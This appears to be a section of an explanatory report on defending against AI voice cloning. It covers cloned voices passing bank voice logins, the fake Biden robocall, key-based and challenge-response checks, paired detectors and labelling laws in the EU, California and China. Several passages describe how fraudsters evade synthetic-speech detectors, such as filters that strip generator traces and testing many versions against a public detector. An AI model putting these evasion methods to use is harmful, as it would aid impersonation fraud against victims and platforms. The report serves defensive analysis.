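Signed histories can also discredit genuine recordings directly. An opponent could use an AI tool to remove a second of hiss from the mayor's clip. The tool would record the edit accurately, but a platform that read the record might label the whole clip as AI-generated. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" attacks for those that make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. They recommend that verification sites show where in a file the edits occurred, and suggest displaying only high-confidence results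 in public tools.

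## What can authenticate a live caller or a voice login?

A telephone call has no file that could carry a signed record, and whoever answers has to decide within seconds. *Defense Against Synthetic Speech* (2026) notes that a verdict that takes minutes may help a forensic review but can come too late to prevent harm during a live call. The most dependable live checks do not rely on how the voice sounds. A secret key on a customer's phone can authenticate a login, and calling back on a known number can authenticate a relative or colleague. These checks fail mostly when a fraudster persuades a genuine customer to pay or a help desk to reset an account.

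### Cloned voices and voice logins

Some banks and government services use speaker verification as a login. *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing* (Tuquero, 2024) describes how a Vice reporter got past his bank's check in February 2023 by phoning its service line and playing clips of his cloned voice. Biometric Update's *Meta declines to make voice tool public* describes an Australian journalist who did the same to his account at Centrelink, a government welfare service. Both men attacked their own accounts, so they could supply any personal details and as much of their speech as they needed. The cases show that cloned speech could beat systems in everyday use, but not how often.

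In a laboratory test, Hong, Jiang and colleagues set a speaker verifier's threshold so that it accepted only 0.01% of ordinary impostors, then cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers from 20 minutes of recordings each. The verifier accepted 43.1% of the clones made with RVC, 56.2% of those made with GPT-SoVITS and 82.7% of those made with Bert-VITS2. All three generators are free to download. They describe this as a bypass of commercial systems, but they trained the verifier themselves on a public dataset, so a bank's product might do better or worse.

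Voice verification was vulnerable before modern voice cloning. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) lists a 2015 experiment in which voice conversion based on a few minutes of speech got past verifiers 80% to 90% of the time. Recent generators have mainly made the attack cheaper and easier.

### How banks and governments responded

In its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rules out voice comparison for people logging in to US government systems. It allows other biometrics, such as fingerprints, but only together with a physical device that the user holds.

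NIST also requires any biometric system to accept no more than one ordinary impostor in 10,000. Hong, Jiang and colleagues' verifier, set to that rate, accepted up to 83% of clones. A voice login can therefore meet NIST's limit and still give little protection against cloning.

The guidelines don't bind private banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that he was terrified that some financial institutions apparently still accepted voiceprints, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections*. *Scam of the day*, a February 2026 post on the consumer blog Scamicide, described voice verification as a service many banks offered. Neither source gives the number of banks that use it.

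Other banks have kept the voice check and added to it. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes combinations such as a voice with a PIN or a security question, along with deepfake detection. If a clone usually passes the voice check, the PIN provides most of the security in a voice-and-PIN login.

ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that synthetic-voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024, and that roughly one banking call in 750 was flagged as potentially fraudulent. This rate is close to the one call in 1,000 assumed in the call-centre example, although the flagged calls probably included false alarms and frauds that used no synthetic speech.

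### Adding a detector or replacing the voice

Adding a detector lets a bank keep a login that customers find easy. McConvey (2026) reports in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* that vendors including Pindrop now sell checks that run continuously during a conversation.

A detector helps more when it is familiar with the attacker's generator. Suppose the verifier accepts 83% of clones, the detector has the error rates reported by Hong, Jiang and colleagues (0.83% on familiar generators and about 25% on unfamiliar ones), and the two systems make their mistakes independently. About 0.7% of clones from familiar generators would then pass both checks, compared with about 21% from unfamiliar ones. At the 25% error rate, the detector would also turn away about a quarter of genuine customers. A stronger detector would do better, but the bank would have to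 keep updating it and testing it on telephone audio.

The alternative is a device-bound key. When a customer enrols, their phone creates two linked numbers: a private key, which it keeps in protected storage, and a public key, which it gives to the bank. At each login, the bank sends a new random number. The customer unlocks the private key with a PIN or fingerprint, and the phone uses it to sign the random number. The bank checks the signature with the public key, which can't produce signatures.

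An attacker can't reuse a recording of an earlier login because the random number changes each time. In the versions that NIST considers resistant to phishing, the response is also tied to the bank's web address or to the specific connection, so a fake website can't pass it on to the real bank.

Better speech synthesis doesn't weaken this check because the voice plays no part in it. An attacker without the private key would have to guess it or break the mathematics behind the signature. NIST requires a strength of at least 112 bits, which means an attack would take about 2¹¹², or 5 × 10³³, attempts. Advances in codebreaking could reduce that number, and a flaw in the phone's software could expose the key.

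One-time codes are a weaker substitute because a customer can read one aloud to a fraudster, who enters it on the bank's real site. NIST doesn't count such codes as resistant to phishing, and it restricts those sent over the telephone network. Organizations that send codes this way must offer an alternative and plan to replace them. The FIDO Alliance's *Banking’s Authentication Problem Has Changed* criticizes text-message codes and approval prompts on similar grounds, though the alliance is an industry body that promotes key-based logins.

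### Where a key can still fail

A bank needs some way to restore access for customers who lose their phones. If a customer can register a new phone by calling a help desk that accepts a familiar voice as proof of identity, a fraudster with a cloned voice can do the same, so the account is only as secure as that call. The bank could instead require a second registered device or a branch visit, but this would lock some genuine customers out for longer.

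A thief who steals the phone still has to unlock the key. NIST limits the number of wrong attempts and requires the service to cancel the key as soon as a customer reports the phone lost. Some keys can be copied between a customer's devices, which makes recovery easier but gives thieves more places to steal them from.

In telephone banking, an agent can ask the customer to approve a prompt in the bank's app during the call, but the approval shows only that the customer's phone responded. If a fraudster is talking to the bank while an accomplice persuades the customer to tap "approve", the bank will accept the wrong caller. The prompt should therefore state what the customer is approving and warn them to refuse if they didn't call the bank.

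No login check can stop a genuine customer who has been persuaded to send money. Seth (2026), in *When your voice is no longer proof*, describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who was called by someone who sounded like an acquaintance and asked for money for a relative in hospital. He transferred 95,990 rupees in less than an hour. A device-bound key would not have stopped the transfer, because it would have correctly confirmed that he was the account holder.

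Companies lose larger sums in the same way. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) cites a $25 million transfer that an employee authorised after a video call with a fake finance chief. Fraudsters used AI impersonation to take €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram in 2026, according to *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026). Americans reported losing $893 million to scams involving AI in 2025, according to FBI figures quoted by the Dallas Fed. That total covers every kind of AI scam but omits cases in which the victim never realised AI was involved.

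### Signed telephone numbers

Phone companies can authenticate the number a call comes from. Fraudsters often "spoof" this number, making a false one appear on the recipient's screen. The United States required phone companies to adopt an authentication system called STIR/SHAKEN on their internet-based networks by June 2021, with some exceptions.

The *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) from the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, explains how caller ID signing works. The company that puts a call on the network signs a short record containing the caller's number and one of three attestation levels, then attaches it to the message that sets up the call. The recipient's phone company checks the signature against the first company's certificate and can use the result to decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

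| Level | What the signing company vouches for |
|---|---|
| A | It originated the call, knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number |
| B | It originated the call and knows the customer, but hasn't verified the link to the number |
| C | It passed the call on and has no relationship with whoever made it |

According to *CallShield* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), the signature is often lost when a call crosses older parts of the telephone network, the system doesn't extend worldwide, and people who answer calls can't easily see the levels. The paper also cites figures showing that a quarter of B-level calls and a third of C-level calls are robocalls.

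### The fake Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters in the state received 9,581 calls in which a recorded voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, later admitted writing the script and hiring an acquaintance to make the recording, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The acquaintance, a magician named Paul Carpenter, told NBC News that the fake took less than 20 minutes to make and cost $1.

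Pindrop identified the generator four days after the calls. The company's chief executive describes the method in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024). Pindrop removed silence and noise from the 39-second recording, reduced it to telephone quality and scored 155 quarter-second segments. It then compared traces in the speech with those of 122 text-to-speech systems and found a 99% likelihood that the speech came from ElevenLabs or a system with similar components. Carpenter later confirmed that he had used ElevenLabs.

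ElevenLabs' own classifier did much worse on the publicly available recording. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports that Bloomberg ran a copy from the state attorney general through the tool and got a 2% likelihood that ElevenLabs had made it. The same tool gave 84% for Pindrop's cleaned copy. Tuquero also got 2% when she repeated the test in March. Of the other three public tools she tried, one rated the call likely human, one returned an error, and one gave a 69.7% likelihood that it was AI-generated.

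This is the best-documented case of a detector being tested on real misuse of its paired generator, and the detector misclassified the ordinary recording. The telephone line and the way people recorded the call are more likely causes than a new generator model, because the detector recognised the cleaned copy. ElevenLabs had claimed more than 90% accuracy on codec-processed audio, and one failure doesn't disprove that figure. But a moderator on the company's support channel said the detector could identify ElevenLabs audio only from the raw file, which a person answering a telephone doesn't have.

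Caller authentication failed too. Voters' screens showed the household phone number of a local political operative who was running a write-in campaign for Biden and had nothing to do with the calls. The phone company Lingo Telecom originated 3,978 of the calls and signed them all at level A.

The FCC's *Order* (2024) explains why. Kramer had hired a broadcasting company, which used Life Corporation to transmit the calls through Lingo. Life had certified to Lingo that it would identify its own customers and check that they had the right to use their numbers. Lingo relied on that promise, its earlier research on Life and Life's 16-year calling history. It did nothing further to find out whether Life's customers had the right to use that number.

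The FCC proposed a $2 million fine for Lingo and settled for $1 million in August 2024. According to Mintz (2024), a law firm, the settlement allows Lingo to give level A only to calls from numbers it supplied itself. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) fined Kramer $6 million in September for using misleading caller ID.

Correct signing would have made the calls easier to block, but it wouldn't have revealed that the voice was fake. If Kramer had called from his own number, Lingo could properly have given the calls level A even though they played the same imitation of Biden. The signature would have confirmed his right to use the number without identifying the speaker. A call from a borrowed or stolen phone also comes from a verified number.

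### Putting a key inside the call

Rabhi and colleagues propose a way to authenticate a particular caller over any telephone line. A customer and a bank, or two relatives, store a shared secret key on their phones in advance. During a call, the recipient's phone sends a random challenge, and the caller's phone computes a reply from the challenge and the key. The phones embed both the challenge and the reply in the speech as an inaudible watermark, at one bit every 40 milliseconds.

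The phones can send only 25 bits per second, and telephone lines corrupt some of them, so the phones use error correction and resend messages that fail. Authentication succeeded in 99.2% of tests on clean audio and more than 95% under common distortions. No attacker without the key got through. The whole process took 63 seconds on average, which is tolerable before a large money transfer but slow for an ordinary call. Both sides need the software, and the check identifies a phone that holds the key, so stolen phones and users persuaded to help an attacker remain problems.

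### Asking the caller to do something difficult

Most callers share no key with the person they're calling. Challenge–response tests try to expose a live voice clone by asking the caller to do something that voice conversion handles badly, such as whispering a sentence.

Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024), in *PITCH*, tested 20 such tasks. They collected 18,600 recordings from 100 people, then used a voice converter called FreeVC to make each person's recordings sound like everyone else, which produced 1.6 million fakes. They scored each clip from three measurements:

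score = ⅓ × [task failed (1 or 0) + share of word information lost + (1 − sound quality ÷ 5)]

If a converter turns a whisper into ordinary speech, loses a tenth of the word information and has a quality rating of 4 out of 5, its score is the average of 1 for not whispering, 0.1 for the lost information and 0.2 for the lost quality, or about 0.43. A real whisper with the same clarity and quality scores 0.1. Mittal and colleagues used a threshold of 0.25.

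AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine clip, so guessing gives 50%. The reported AUROC was 56.0% for ordinary speech and averaged 88.7% for the ten best tasks. The table also gives the accuracy of human listeners on a harder set with equal numbers of real and fake clips.

| Task | AUROC of the automatic score | Accuracy of human listeners |
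|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 56% | 52.2% |
| Speaking over instrumental music | 98% | 89.2% |
| Cupping a hand over the mouth | 97% | 84.9% |
| Saying foreign words | 97% | 58.5% |
| Whispering | 92% | 69.6% |

Tasks closer to everyday speech, such as reading more slowly, barely helped. On the ten best tasks, people alone were right 72.6% of the time and the machine alone 87.7%. People who saw the machine's result before deciding reached 79.4%. When the machine's result also replaced their answer if its confidence was higher, accuracy rose to 84.5%, which was still below the machine alone. Mittal and colleagues favour keeping people involved because a call centre can't undo a wrongly ended call.

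The tests would also inconvenience many genuine callers. If both error rates were about 12%, a call centre that challenged all 10,000 callers would catch about 9 of the 10 clones and wrongly flag about 1,200 customers. Reviewers judged that participants had done their tasks properly only 84% of the time, and a genuine caller who does the task wrongly scores at least 0.33, above the threshold. The method therefore makes more sense for callers who already seem suspicious. Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that it would also need adjusting for people with speech impediments.

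Generators have caught up with such tests before. Six of the nine tasks that an earlier study proposed no longer worked well against FreeVC. Mittal and colleagues argue that some task will always defeat a voice clone, because generators don't simulate the physics of the human vocal tract. Their argument is unconvincing because a generator can learn to imitate a whisper from recordings of whispers without simulating a throat. Mittal and colleagues themselves attribute some of FreeVC's failures to a lack of variety in its training data.

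It is unclear whether PITCH's ten best tasks still work. Mittal and colleagues didn't test commercial generators such as ElevenLabs, and live voice conversion has improved since. *X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can convert speech as it arrives into a voice it wasn't trained on. *Zero-VC* (2026) describes another that needs only 20 milliseconds of sound at a time, not counting computing time. These results cover speed, clarity and resemblance to the target in normal speech, but a converter could do well on all three and still fail at whispering. Someone would have to repeat the PITCH experiment with current systems to see whether the tasks still work.

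*Not All Challenges Are Equal* reports more encouraging results from a recent test on video calls, with 108 live sessions of real and face-swapped callers. The detector's score, on the same 0-to-1 scale as AUROC, rose from 0.878 when people sat still to 0.988 when they made requested gestures. This was a small proof of concept on faces, and some gestures helped little or not at all.

### Calling back and family passwords

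People answering a call cannot reliably tell a cloned voice from a real one by ear. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites a study in which listeners correctly identified AI-generated voices about 60% of the time and mistook a clone for the real person about 80% of the time.

Hanging up and calling back works however good the voice clone is, because a new call to the real person's number normally reaches that person. The number has to come from a saved contact or an official document, since a fraudster may supply a false one. In the Kolkata case, the victim contacted his real acquaintance only after paying, and learned at once that the man had never called.

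Calling back is less reliable when a fraudster has taken over the person's phone or number, and it can fail because nobody answers. A company can handle an unanswered call by holding large payments until someone confirms them. These frauds depend on urgency, and a frightened parent is less likely to wait.

A family can also agree on a password in advance. The security company CaraComp's *Deepfake Impersonation* (2026) recommends one for households and a written call-back rule for workplaces. Like a key, a password doesn't depend on the sound of the voice, but it stops being secret once someone says it to the wrong person. The person who answers should therefore ask for it and never offer it, and the family should replace it after any suspicious call.

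Such advice is common, but evidence that people follow it is hard to find. The Ferrari executive's question shows that a personal check can work under pressure, but one case can't establish how many families have agreed on a password, or how many would remember to ask for it if a child seemed to be crying on the line.

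## Is releasing a detector with a voice generator a sound safety practice?

Releasing a detector with a voice generator is a sensible extra precaution, but the detector catches too few attacks to justify releasing a generator that its maker would otherwise withhold. It helps only if the fraudster uses that generator and someone checks the clip. The EU and California now require makers to mark their generators' output and give the public a free way to verify the mark, but neither requires a trained detector.

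### The case for pairing

The case for pairing rests on four claims about a generator's maker:

1. It knows its own output better than anyone else does.
2. It can generate unlimited training examples, all correctly labelled.
3. It can trace a clip to the account that generated it.
4. It can update the detector whenever it releases a new model.

If these claims are true, the maker can build a better detector than an outsider could, and at lower cost.

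The maker of a voice generator knows how it works but has no special knowledge of human speech, which a detector must also recognise, even after the speech has passed through telephone lines and messaging apps. ElevenLabs' classifier failed to recognise an ordinary recording of the fake Biden robocall, while Pindrop, which specialises in telephone audio, named ElevenLabs as the likely source. Makers can reduce this disadvantage by training and testing their detectors on realistic recordings.

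A voice generator's maker can train a detector on unlimited examples of the generator's speech. This is an advantage, especially before a model's release, when outsiders have no examples. However, the examples all come from one company's models, and a detector trained on a single generator often fails on others. To reduce this problem, the maker can also train on speech from other companies' generators.

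Only the maker of a voice generator can trace content to the user who generated it, because only the maker has the account records. Fletcher writes that ElevenLabs designed its systems to do this so that the company can act against misuse. Such tracing would work without a public detector. It also usually happens after the fraud, and it leads to an account that the fraudster may have opened under a false name. The maker of a downloadable model can't trace content this way because it has no such accounts.

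Privacy rules may also limit tracing. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), the EU's voluntary code for companies that must mark synthetic content, makes records of output optional. Companies that keep records must limit how long they store them and give users control over what is logged. Someone planning a fraud could presumably use that control to leave fewer traces.

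The fourth claim is true in principle, but makers don't always act on it, as ElevenLabs' release of Eleven v3 showed. Delaying a new voice model until a free detector is ready also delays the model's revenue, so a company has little commercial reason to wait. A company like Resemble, which sells both, has more reason to keep its detector current.

### How fraudsters can respond

ElevenLabs can recognise speech from its own generator, so a fraudster's simplest response is to use a competitor's or download an open model. The quality may be lower, but free generators are good enough to fool some speaker verifiers.

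King distinguishes three levels of effort. The lowest is using a commercial service that builds a custom voice from a customer's recordings. King expects detectors to recognise this speech readily, because it comes from a known model. The next is making an almost trivial change to an open model, which a typical computer science undergraduate could do with free cloud computing. Such changes have defeated some detectors, though King thinks developers can probably make detectors robust to them. The highest is building a new model or substantially modifying an existing one, which takes expertise and perhaps a few thousand dollars of computing.

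The detector released with a hosted voice generator deals mainly with low-effort fakes, which are the easiest to detect. It is still useful, because fakes such as the Biden robocall can do serious harm, and some fraudsters will use the most convenient tool without considering whether its maker can identify the audio.

Releasing a model's code weakens its detector. King notes that access to Voicebox's code would have let people change the model enough to have a chance of evading Meta's detector. A fraudster can also alter a finished clip without access to the generator. King describes Malafide, an attack that trains a filter to remove the traces a particular generator leaves. A detector that relies heavily on those traces is especially vulnerable to this attack.

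A public detector also lets forgers test their clips before using them. Suppose a detector catches 80% of clips and a forger makes five versions of the same sentence. If the detector's errors were independent, it would catch all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so at least one would get through 67% of the time. In practice, a detector that caught one version would be more likely to catch the rest, because they would share many traces. But the forger could also vary the compression or background noise between versions.

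As with watermark readers, makers can limit this by restricting uploads and withholding detailed scores. They can also give access only to experts such as journalists and fraud investigators, but then a parent with a suspicious voicemail can't use the tool.

### What listeners learn from the tool

To use a paired detector, a listener has to suspect that a voice is fake, have a recording of it, guess which company's generator made it and find that company's detector. A parent who gets a frightening call from someone who sounds like their child is unlikely to do any of this before sending money, however accurate the detector is.

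A listener who does use the tool may take a negative result as proof that a clip is genuine, though it can prove as little as a missing watermark. If 10% of the clips sent to a newsroom are fake, 30% of those fakes come from the detector's generator, and the detector catches 80% of that group but no other fakes, a negative result lowers the chance that a clip is fake only from 10% to about 7.8%, ignoring false positives.

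Visible labels raise a similar concern. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) quotes the bill's author, Senator Becker, warning that they imply unlabelled content is authentic. For a paired detector, better wording would help. "We found no sign that our models made this clip" is accurate, while "no AI detected" implies much more than the tool can establish.

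### How many attacks would a paired detector catch?

A simple formula shows why a good detector may have little effect on fraud:

share of attacks caught = share made with that generator × share of those clips that someone checks × detection rate after processing

The last factor is the detector's success on clips as people receive them, after compression, editing or a telephone call. Suppose that fraudsters use the generator for 30% of attacks, that someone checks 20% of those clips and that the detector catches 80% of the clips it checks. These numbers are invented. They give

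0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.048

The detector therefore catches 4.8% of attacks. The table shows what happens when one or more of the factors changes.

| Situation | Share of attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 4.8% |
| The detector never misses a clip it checks | 6% |
| Fraudsters use only this generator | 16% |
| Someone checks every clip | 24% |
| Equally good tools cover 90% of attacks, and someone checks every clip | 72% |

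Doubling any one factor doubles the result, but the smallest factor, in this example the share of clips checked, has the most room to grow. Checking every clip would add 19.2 percentage points, while a perfect detector would add 1.2. Makers usually advertise the detection rate, which is already the highest of the three factors.

The factors can also affect each other. If a third of the fraudsters who use the generator switched to another because of the detector, the generator's share would fall from 30% to 20% and the detector would catch 3.2% of attacks. A detection rate measured before release therefore can't predict how much fraud the detector will stop. The detector might still do some good if the switch makes some fakes less convincing.

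A social media platform that scans every upload has the biggest advantage because it doesn't rely on listeners to be suspicious. In the example, it would catch 24% of attacks, five times as many as when listeners decide what to check. But it would also have to scan far more harmless clips than a listener who checks one suspicious recording.

Suppose the platform receives a million voice clips a day. A hundred are attacks, 30 of them made with this generator. Another 20,000 are harmless clips made with the same generator, such as video narration. The detector catches 80% of the generator's speech and wrongly flags 0.8% of everything else.

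The detector would flag 24 attacks, about 16,000 harmless clips from the generator and about 7,800 other clips. Only about one flag in 1,000 would be an attack. Most of the flags would correctly identify speech from the generator, so the platform could reasonably use them to add labels. To remove clips or accuse people of fraud, it would also need other evidence, such as a complaint from the person whose voice was copied.

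Scanning uploads also does not stop fraudulent phone calls, where the victim and the caller may be the only people who hear the fake voice.

### Does a detector make release safer?

If a company is going to release a voice generator anyway, adding a detector is usually an improvement, as long as people understand the detector's limits. Using the detector as a reason to release the generator is harder to defend. Betker listed Tortoise's classifier among his reasons for releasing the generator openly, whereas Meta built a detector for Voicebox but still withheld the model.

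In the example, the detector catches 20% × 80% = 16% of the attacks made with its generator. Some of those attacks would have happened with another tool if the generator had been withheld. If more than 16% of the attacks made with the generator happen only because it is available, releasing it adds more attacks than the detector catches. This assumes that nobody would have caught the attacks made with other tools, and that catching an attack prevents its harm.

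The answer therefore depends on how much the generator adds to what fraudsters can already do, and on the benefits of release. A model no better than several free ones may lead to few extra attacks, with or without a detector, but one that copies a voice much more convincingly, or makes live cloning much easier, could lead to many. As a benefit, King points to personalised synthetic voices for people who are losing their own. A company can offer that service without releasing the model's code, and can then check that each customer has the right to use the voice.

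### Legal duties in the EU

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The article doesn't specify whether providers should use a watermark, signed metadata or a trained detector.

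The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. According to the law firm Cobalt, providers don't have to mark content that was already in circulation before August, although the Commission recommends doing so where technically feasible.

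The code of practice by Bontcheva and colleagues requires audio files to carry both a digitally signed record in the metadata and an inaudible watermark. A company may use another method, perhaps a single mark, if it can prove to the authorities that the method works at least as well. Signatories must also offer a free tool that reads their marks, and they must give the public access to it if the public may encounter the content.

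A trained detector, meant to recognise a company's output after someone has stripped the marks, is optional. Bontcheva and colleagues write that such detectors were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the law's quality requirements, which is consistent with the criticism of them in the Commission's study. Companies that offer a detector may restrict its results to verified experts.

Some of the code's rules would have prevented problems with ElevenLabs' classifier. Signatories must test their marks and readers before they put a system on the market and regularly afterwards. They can retire a reader only if its replacement works at least as well and still recognises older marked content. Where possible, a reader's result must also show whether it comes from metadata, a watermark or a trained detector.

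The code requires broad testing but sets no maximum error rate. Tests must cover short and long clips, ordinary compression, voice enhancement, changes of pitch, and audio that someone has played aloud and recorded again. Companies must also consider attackers who remove marks or copy them onto other content. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies use their own, and the code doesn't require them to publish the results.

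The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, but Article 50(2) still binds companies that don't sign. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section for generator makers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Resemble (European Commission, 2026). ElevenLabs was not on the list.

Open models are only partly covered. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50, so providers of open systems that generate speech must mark the output. But the duty falls on providers of systems, and a developer who releases only a model can choose whether to follow the code. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage model developers to build in a watermark and provide a reader for it before release. Signatories must usually forbid users to remove metadata marks, but for open-source releases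 they need only advise against it in the documentation.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026 and initially required large providers to offer a free "AI detection tool". According to TechInformed, the tool had to show whether the provider's own system had created or altered a clip and report any provenance data it found, so it was narrower than a general detector.

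Lawmakers soon replaced the detection tool with a "disclosure verification tool" through an amendment, SB 1000, in force since 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes this as replacing the act's core detection mechanism. The new name fits better because the tool has to work with the hidden disclosure that providers must put in their audio.

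SB 1000 requires the hidden disclosure to identify the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation (CalMatters, 2026). The disclosure must follow recognised industry standards and, where technically feasible, be extremely hard to remove. Providers may direct users to another company's tool and limit access to prevent misuse. The law sets no minimum accuracy for the tool.

SB 1000 also removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the act now covers anyone who produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in California. That appears to include a lone developer who puts a voice generator online. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation.

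California also goes further than the EU on open models. From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) prohibits websites that host downloadable models from knowingly offering a system that lacks the required disclosures. This could keep copies without the watermark step off the main hosting sites, but it wouldn't stop someone from downloading a compliant model and removing the step themselves. SB 1000 requires a provider to act if it knows that an identifiable licensee has done this, but the provider doesn't have to look for such cases.

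From the same date, large social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms will also have to check the content they distribute for standard provenance data. This could raise the share of clips checked on those platforms to nearly 100%, but only for marks that follow a widely adopted standard. The law excludes telecommunications services, so it doesn't cover ordinary telephone calls.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. Services that generate speech must add an audible notice, such as a spoken message, or prominently display a visible one where people use the service. They must also record in the file's metadata that the content is synthetic and which service produced it. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

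Chinese platforms must check uploads for this metadata. If they find none but detect other signs of synthesis, they must label the clip as suspected synthetic content. A trained detector could help with this, though the measures don't specify one. The marking duties apply to online services, so they don't cover someone who runs a downloaded model privately, but that person must still declare synthetic content when posting it on a platform.

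| Jurisdiction | What the maker must provide | Is a trained detector required? | Does the law reach open models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A machine-readable mark, and under the code a free reader | No, the code makes it optional | Yes for open systems, but developers who release only a model can choose whether to follow the code |
| California | A hidden disclosure and a free tool to verify it | No | Yes, and hosting sites have duties from January 2027 |
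| China | A notice for listeners and a metadata record | No | Only when someone offers the model as an online service |

### Giving samples to independent detector makers

A maker could do more good by helping other companies detect its generator's speech than by building its own detector. Before releasing a new generator, it could send samples to several detector makers so they have time to update the tools that banks and platforms already use. This would address the smallest factor in the formula, because those tools check clips even if no listener visits the generator maker's website.

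The sample set can be small. Huang and colleagues got good results with 2,500 clips from each generator, about seven hours of speech at ten seconds a clip. The samples should include several languages, many consenting speakers, and copies passed through telephone lines and common codecs.

Detector makers should test their existing tools on the samples before training on some of them. The first test would show how well each detector handles a new generator. Repeating it on the remaining samples after each update would measure how long the detectors take to catch up.

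Sharing the samples privately is better than posting them online. King warns that public datasets can end up in the huge speech collections that developers use to train general-purpose models. Detectors later built on those models may then be tested on clips that were in the training data, which inflates their scores. A neutral organisation could hold back some of the samples, especially since companies such as Resemble compete in both generation and detection.

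In 2024 ElevenLabs announced a partnership that would give the detection company Reality Defender access to its models and data. Such access can help a detector catch more fakes, but it doesn't teach the detector about unfamiliar human speech, and false positives were Reality Defender's main weakness in the Podonos test.

Sharing samples from an open model before its release gives detector makers a head start of perhaps a few weeks. Once the model is released, anyone can generate more samples or modify it. The model's maker should therefore include speech from several retrained versions, as Ge and colleagues did in their experiment.

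### Retesting and publishing the errors

A maker that offers its own detector should test it on every new model before release and publish the result. If the detector does much worse on the new model, the maker can delay the release, improve the detector or warn users at launch. Google's researchers came close to this when they tested the AudioLM detector on SPEAR-TTS, whereas ElevenLabs published no error rate for v3.

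A useful report on a detector would give separate error rates for old and new models, telephone recordings, short edits, other companies' generators and human speakers in various conditions. A tool that recognises only one company's output is correct to label another company's fake "not ours". Publishing how often it gives synthetic speech that label would make clear that a negative result doesn't mean a human was speaking.

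The EU code requires signatories to measure errors on other content as well as their own, "possibly including" content from other AI systems, and to avoid testing on data they used in development. But a company can satisfy the code with an internal report. Neural Defend, which sells a detector, has published more than the code requires, including its tool's failures on replayed speech and in particular languages. Resemble has entered its detector in outside benchmarks that include other companies' generators. Either practice gives a buyer better evidence than a single accuracy figure from the maker's own test.

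### Sharing mark readers

Listeners should be able to check a clip without knowing which company made it. Google's SynthID portal detects watermarks from several companies, though not from ElevenLabs. Signatories to the EU code must make their watermark readers work together to some extent by 2 February 2027.

The code allows companies to do this by building a shared reader that other signatories may join, or by agreeing on a standard way for one tool to send a clip to each company's reader. They can also add a small public signpost to the audio that shows which reader to use, so that a tool doesn't have to run every reader on every clip. But the signpost has to survive the same editing and compression as the watermark, and Bontcheva and colleagues require companies to make sure that it doesn't weaken the watermark or create new opportunities for misuse.

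If the shared reader in the example covered the generators behind 70% of attacks instead of 30%, it would catch 11.2% of attacks instead of 4.8%, with the other factors unchanged. If a platform also ran the reader on every upload, it would catch 56%. It would still miss attacks from unmarked open models, so the platform would also need a broadly trained detector from an independent company.
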